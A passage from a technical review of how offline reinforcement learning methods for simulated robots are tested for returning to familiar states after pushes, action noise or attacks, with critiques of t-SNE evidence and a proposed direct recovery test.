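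SDC loses a smaller share of its score than RORL in seven of the nine cases, but its actual score is lower in all nine, so a smaller percentage loss doesn't always mean a better policy. On HalfCheetah, SDC runs at roughly the pace of the robot in the logged data to begin with, so it has less speed to lose. Someone choosing a policy for a real machine would care about both figures, because the percentage loss measures how sensitive the policy is and the score measures how well it does the job.

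### Noise on the policy's own actions

Mao and colleagues trained SCAS on standard D4RL logs, then tested it while adding Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.5 to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps, which left the policy partly in control. They compared it with CQL, SDC and TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that also trains the policy to copy logged actions. In plots of the scores over five training runs, SCAS scores higher than all three at every level of disturbance, and its scores fall less as the number of noisy steps grows.

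During training, SCAS adds noise directly to the state, changing each normalized dimension by 0.003. This test instead disturbs the motor commands, typically by a quarter of their full range. The simulator then computes where the robot goes, so the resulting states are all physically possible.

The effect can also build up over several steps. In the one-number system, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and actions have no limit, a policy that never corrects its errors is typically 1.1 off course after 5 noisy steps and 2.2 after 20. A policy that fully corrects each error on the next step is never more than about 0.5 off on average, however long the noise lasts. It is therefore useful to vary the number of noisy steps, because a correcting policy should degrade much more slowly than one that doesn't correct. SCAS's flatter curves fit this pattern.

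These results don't prove that SCAS learned to return to familiar states. Many D4RL logs come from policies that choose their actions partly at random, so they already contain some of the states that follow a noisy action. A policy that stays close to good logged behaviour would also do well in those states. The comparison includes neither RORL nor OSR, so it doesn't show whether SCAS is more robust than a smoothed policy. RORL would be an especially relevant baseline because it is designed for sensor errors, whereas action noise moves the agent to a different state.

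### Adversarial attacks

The appendix to the OSR paper adds a comparison under adversarial attacks and experiments on another out-of-distribution version of the MuJoCo tasks. Jiang, Yao and Tan use RORL as their reference for these attacks, which give the policy a false reading of the robot's state without moving the robot.

An attack on the policy's observations acts like a sensor error, so a policy that corrects displacements could do worse than one that ignores them. A good score under attack is therefore evidence that the policy isn't too sensitive to its inputs. The knock test and the action-noise test measure recovery better because they displace the robot itself.

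### Testing from the policy's own failures

In all the disturbed tests so far, the designers chose the shift or force in advance. *SafeExplorer* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a different setting, where a separate recovery policy takes over when a robot that is still learning gets into trouble. Unlike the four offline methods, this policy trains in a simulator, from widely varied starting positions that imitate the learner's likely failures.

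The paper points out that a test from such starts measures recovery only from states the designer samples, and the learner may end up in others. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the random starts always leave the robot face up, but a policy can flip it over while learning. The paper therefore recommends collecting states where the robot is about to fail and control would pass to the recovery policy, then measuring how often that policy saves the robot in a single attempt. On Walker2d, this rate predicted how well the recovery policy worked in use, but the policy's return during training did not.

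Researchers could adapt this measurement to offline policies by running a trained policy in the simulator, saving states from shortly before each failure, and starting several policies from every saved state. Pooling the states from all the methods' failures would keep the test from favouring one method. The test would also cover slow drift, which sudden lapses of control and random action noise do not imitate well.

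## Whether the agent's states go back to the data

A policy that keeps its reward after a push may have returned to states in the log, or it may be earning the same reward in states outside it. Evidence about which states the policy visits is more limited than evidence about its reward, and consists mostly of pictures.

### The same reward from different states

In another made-up version of the one-number system, the log contains only the states 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, because the behaviour policy always stepped from 2.0 to one of the other two and back. Each step earns a reward of 1 as long as the state is between −5 and 5, just as a walking robot might earn a fixed reward for staying upright. During a test run, a push moves the agent to 3.5.

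A "returning" policy takes actions −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, which move the agent from 3.5 to 2.9, 2.6 and 2.5, and then follows the log. An "idle" policy copies the log at logged states but takes action 0 everywhere else, so the agent stays at 3.5. After 20 steps each policy has earned 20, the same as without the push, so a test that reports the percentage loss would give 0 for both.

If the reward were the state itself, the idle policy would earn 3.5 per step, more than a policy that has returned to the logged states, which would earn at most 2.5. A similar problem arises for robots rewarded mostly for speed. Reward can also drop even when the agent returns to the data, since a robot that goes limp and then recovers completely still loses some reward.

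### Maps of the states a policy visits

The clearest published picture comes from GridWorld, where the state is just a position, so Zhang and colleagues could map where each policy went against the logged data. The test runs started slightly above the logged starts. They read the map as showing that SDC keeps the agent within the region the log covers, while BEAR does not. They left CQL off the map because its states resemble BEAR's. This is evidence of a return, because the runs began outside the logged starts and the map shows positions without distortion. However, the test shifted the starts by at most 0.1, and the map gives no distances or times.

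Zhang and colleagues trained SDC, CQL and BEAR for a million updates each on the medium-expert log for HalfCheetah, a robot with 17 state variables. They then ran the trained policies to collect 100,000 states and plotted these over the logged ones. The comparison with CQL uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and the comparison with BEAR is a scatter plot. The researchers describe SDC's divergence from the log as slight. CQL and BEAR cover only part of the logged area and also produce states outside it.

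Mao and colleagues made similar plots for the same log, with 50,000 states each from SCAS, CQL, TD3+BC and the log itself. They ran t-SNE once on all 200,000 states, so positions are comparable across panels. SCAS's states lie almost entirely within the area the log covers, while CQL and TD3+BC tend to produce states outside it.

Another panel colours each state by its value, as estimated by TD3, an online algorithm that Mao and colleagues trained in the simulator until it converged. The states that CQL and TD3+BC reach outside the data have extremely low values. SCAS rarely visits one low-value area inside the data, and Mao and colleagues attribute this to its value weights. The colours help to distinguish harmful departures from the data from harmless ones, but TD3 learned its values from states that it visited itself, so its estimates for states that only a failing agent reaches may be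 unreliable.

The scores don't fit this account well. On this log, TD3+BC scores 90.7 and SCAS scores 91.7 with a spread of 2.7. If TD3+BC often entered states from which little reward is possible, it should score much lower. It may enter them only rarely, or the plotted agent may be a poor one. Mao and colleagues trained that agent themselves but took the 90.7 score from another paper.

### What overlap in a t-SNE plot means

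The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method has three steps:

1. For each state, convert the distances to all the other states into probabilities of being a neighbour, using a bell curve centred on that state. The width of the curve differs from state to state, so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours.
2. Place one dot per state on a page and compute neighbour probabilities for the dots, this time with the same curve for all of them.
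3. Move the dots until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible, as measured by a KL divergence.

The plot therefore mostly preserves which states are neighbours, but the varying widths in step 1 remove much of the information about how close those neighbours are. Suppose one state's three neighbours lie 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 away, and another state's lie 1, 2 and 3 away. With widths of 0.2 and 2, both states get the neighbour probabilities 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. So a robot ten times as far from the logged states as usual can appear right beside them in the plot.

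The KL divergence also penalizes placing true neighbours far apart much more than it penalizes placing dissimilar states close together, so some dots overlap even though their states differ. A separate island of dots is more informative, because its states are usually closer to one another than to the logged states. But the width of the gap in the plot doesn't measure how far those states are from the data, and a small, consistent change in gait could produce an island.

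The plots also don't show when the agent visited each state. A HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so 50,000 states make up 50 runs. One run that leaves the data at the start and never returns adds 1,000 outlying dots, the same number as 50 runs that each leave for 20 steps and come back.

Neither paper describes pushing the agent or shifting its starting state in these HalfCheetah runs. The overlap is fair evidence that SDC and SCAS stay closer to the data than the methods they were compared with, but it doesn't show whether they can return to the data after leaving it.

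### One robot, frame by frame

Jiang, Yao and Tan do show a return after a disturbance, in what they call a toy example. Pictures taken ten steps apart show HalfCheetah under the behaviour policy, then in two runs where 20 random steps have knocked it off course. The OSR policy controls the robot in one of these runs, and the inverse dynamics model controls it in the other. It recovers in both, and the appendix has similar sequences for Hopper and Walker2d.

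Jiang, Yao and Tan give the inverse model the corresponding state in the behaviour policy's run as its target, which a policy doesn't get. The inverse model's recovery is therefore evidence that it can steer toward a known target from an unfamiliar state, and only the other run is evidence about the policy.

A picture shows the robot's posture, but nine of HalfCheetah's 17 state variables are velocities, so the robot can have a familiar posture while moving at an unfamiliar speed. The frames are also ten steps, or half a second, apart, so they could miss a stumble. There is no matching run with CQL, or with OSR trained without noise, so the sequence can't establish that the return term made the difference.

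### Counting the steps out of a hole in the data

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a maze experiment in which Mao and colleagues removed the data from a rectangular region and started the robot inside it. SCAS took an average of 22.8 steps to get out, with a spread of 3.1 across five training runs, while IQL took 37.7, with a spread of 6.7.

Mao and colleagues cut out the rectangle themselves, so this measure doesn't require anyone to choose how far from the data counts as unfamiliar. But a policy that simply heads for the goal would also do well on it, as with the scores from this maze. The count stops when the robot first leaves, even if it later goes back in, and the average depends on how the count treats a run that never leaves. Velocity is also part of the robot's state, so the robot could cross the edge at a speed that no logged run had there.

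Mao and colleagues suggest that, without training noise, SCAS still avoids leaving the data but can't return to it as reliably. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they recorded only scores in the AntMaze experiment, not the states the agent visited.

DASP's density score could in principle track a whole run, but Jiang, Jiang and Tan tested it only one step ahead from logged states.

### Stand-ins for recovery

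One could also measure the error between a policy's actions and an expert's actions at states the expert visited. The returning and idle policies would both have zero error on the small log above, because they differ only at states like 3.5. A low error is good evidence that a policy imitates the expert at the states the expert visited, but not evidence of what it does elsewhere.

*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen and Yoo, 2025) trains a policy that turns random noise into an action in a single step, where an earlier method needed several. The part of the loss that keeps the policy close to the log covers only logged states, where it trains the policy to reproduce the logged actions. The method averages 92.5 on nine D4RL running tasks, against 87.9 for the slower method it builds on. That is a clear gain, but it comes from ordinary test runs, which don't show how the policy would respond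 if the agent were pushed.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, come closer to testing recovery, using robot arms that learn from demonstrations. In simulation, they move an object mid-task to a place outside its training area. A world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next, runs alongside the policy. The system treats the situation as unfamiliar when the prediction and the observation differ by more than a threshold.

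If the object has moved 12 centimetres to the right, the arm first moves the same distance to the right. It then picks up the object as if nothing had moved, using the world model's predictions in place of the camera's view. Finally, it moves 12 centimetres to the left, which puts the arm and the object where they would have been without the disturbance.

The scene does return to something like the training data, but a hand-written rule sets when this happens. The return starts once the gripper has closed when picking up an object, or after a set time when pouring. The last move reverses the measured offset, so the policy doesn't have to learn when or how far to go back. The method succeeded in 73.8 percent of runs over ten simulated tasks, compared with 23.9 percent for a policy with the same object tracking but no world model. These rates measure whether the whole procedure completes the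 task. A measured time to return would mostly reflect the rule.

This system compares prediction with observation throughout a run, which would also be useful in a test of offline policies. It returns to the camera's view only when the difference is small again. A step-by-step record of the difference can show when a deviation begins and ends. For offline policies, the record should also include the distance between the robot's state and the logged data, because a robot can be exactly where a model predicted and still be far from the data.

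### A direct test of recovery

A direct test could run in a simulator after offline training is complete:

1. Run the trained policies, push the robot's body for a few steps, and save the simulator's full state when the push ends.
2. Start every method from every saved state.
3. At each step, compute the distance from the robot's state to the nearest logged state.
4. Count a run as returned when that distance falls below a tolerance and stays there for a set number of steps.
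5. Report the share of runs that have returned after, say, 10, 50 and 200 steps.
6. Repeat the runs without a push.

The pushes should be much larger than the training noise. SCAS's noise of 0.003 moves HalfCheetah's normalized state by about 0.012 in total, so a push that leaves the robot 0.5 from the nearest logged state is about 40 times as large. A push also disturbs the state differently from independent noise. Every method should start from the same saved states, because a push of the same force would displace a fast robot and a slow one differently, and the methods would then face different problems.

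Researchers could set aside some of the logged runs, measure how far their states lie from the remaining runs, and use the 95th percentile of those distances as the tolerance. They would need to set aside whole runs rather than single states, because a single state usually has a very close neighbour one step earlier in the same run, which would make the tolerance far too strict.

The share of runs that return is more informative than the average time to return. Suppose policy X returns in 20 of 100 runs, within 5 steps, while policy Y returns in 90 of 100 and takes 30 steps. Averaged over the runs that return, X looks at least six times as fast, although it fails in 80 runs. Returning may be impossible from some saved states, such as one where a robot is on its back and cannot get up. The test could exclude a state if no method returned from it and a controller trained in the simulator also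 failed.

Runs without a push show whether a policy is normally near the data. DASP's fast HalfCheetah may spend its ordinary runs in sparsely covered states. If so, a push doesn't take it away from the data, and there is no return to measure. Its distance from its own undisturbed states would still show whether it gets back to its usual gait. That kind of stability is also useful, but it's different from returning to the data.

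The test also needs a smoothing-only control. It would use the same critics, logs and amount of tuning as the full method, but would train the policy only to act at the perturbed state ŝ as it does at s, as RORL does. Another control would keep the return term and set the noise to zero. If either control returns to the data as often as the full method, the test has not detected any benefit from training the policy to return from perturbed states.

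With 100 saved states, the share of test runs that return to the data has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points for one trained agent. Results also vary between training runs, so each method would need several trained agents, with a separate result for each.

### The measures on three short runs

The earlier example can illustrate the calculations. A third, "one-way" policy takes −0.6 at every state. All three policies start at 3.5 after the push, and the logged states are still 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The table gives each policy's state and, in brackets, its distance to the nearest logged state:

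| Steps after the push | Returning policy | One-way policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 1 | 2.9 (0.4) | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 2 | 2.6 (0.1) | 2.3 (0.2) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 3 | 2.5 (0) | 1.7 (0.2) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 4 | 2.0 (0) | 1.1 (0.4) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 5 | 2.5 (0) | 0.5 (1.0) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| 6 | 2.0 (0) | −0.1 (1.6) | 3.5 (1.0) |

Take a tolerance of 0.25, which is half the spacing between logged states, and require the agent to stay within it for three steps in a row. The measures are then:

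| Measure | Returning policy | One-way policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over six steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First step within the tolerance | 2 | 2 | never |
| Returned and stayed for three steps | yes | no | no |
| Average distance over steps 1 to 6 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Distance after six steps | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The reward is the same for all three runs. Only one run counts as returning to the data, but without the three-step requirement two would, because the one-way policy passes straight through the data. The two distance measures also rank the failures differently, since the one-way policy is closer to the data than the idle policy on average but farther away at the end.

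The result also depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.45, the one-way policy stays within it from step 1 to step 4, so it counts as having returned. A run without a push would show the problem, because the one-way policy would still move from 2.0 to 1.4 and then to 0.8, which is 0.7 from the nearest logged state.

A smoothing-only control would also return to the data here. In this log, the behaviour policy always steps from 2.5 back to 2.0, so a policy that extends the action at 2.5 to nearby states takes −0.5 at 3.5. It moves to 3.0, then 2.5, then 2.0, and meets the tolerance at step 2, as the returning policy does. Because the log already contains the correcting action, a method's return to the data here would not show that its return term helped.

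### The choice of distance

For a real robot, the distance combines quantities with different units, and the choice of scale can change which state is farther from the data. Suppose one robot's joint angle differs from its value in the nearest logged state by 0.2, and another robot's speed differs by 0.5. In raw units, the second robot is farther away. Dividing by the standard deviations from the earlier normalization example, 0.2 for the angle and 5 for the speed, gives distances of 1 and 0.1, so the first robot is ten times as far away.

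Neither scale measures how hard a deviation is to correct. The cart from the discussion of training noise needs four steps to correct a position error of 0.1 but only one to correct a speed error of 0.5, apart from a shift of about 0.01 in position. Researchers could instead count the steps a good controller needs to return to the data, but this requires training such a controller for every task.

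The nearest logged state may also be a bad one. If the log contains falls, as the medium-replay logs may, a robot that falls after a push could end up close to a logged state and count as having returned. Averaging the distance to the ten nearest logged states would help if the log contains only one fall, but not if it contains thousands.

The test could avoid this by using state values, like those shown by colour in SCAS's plot, and counting a return only if the logged states near the robot's new state have about the same value as its state before the push. The values would have to come from a critic trained in the simulator on a wide range of states, including falls, because a critic trained only on good runs would be unreliable where the check matters most.
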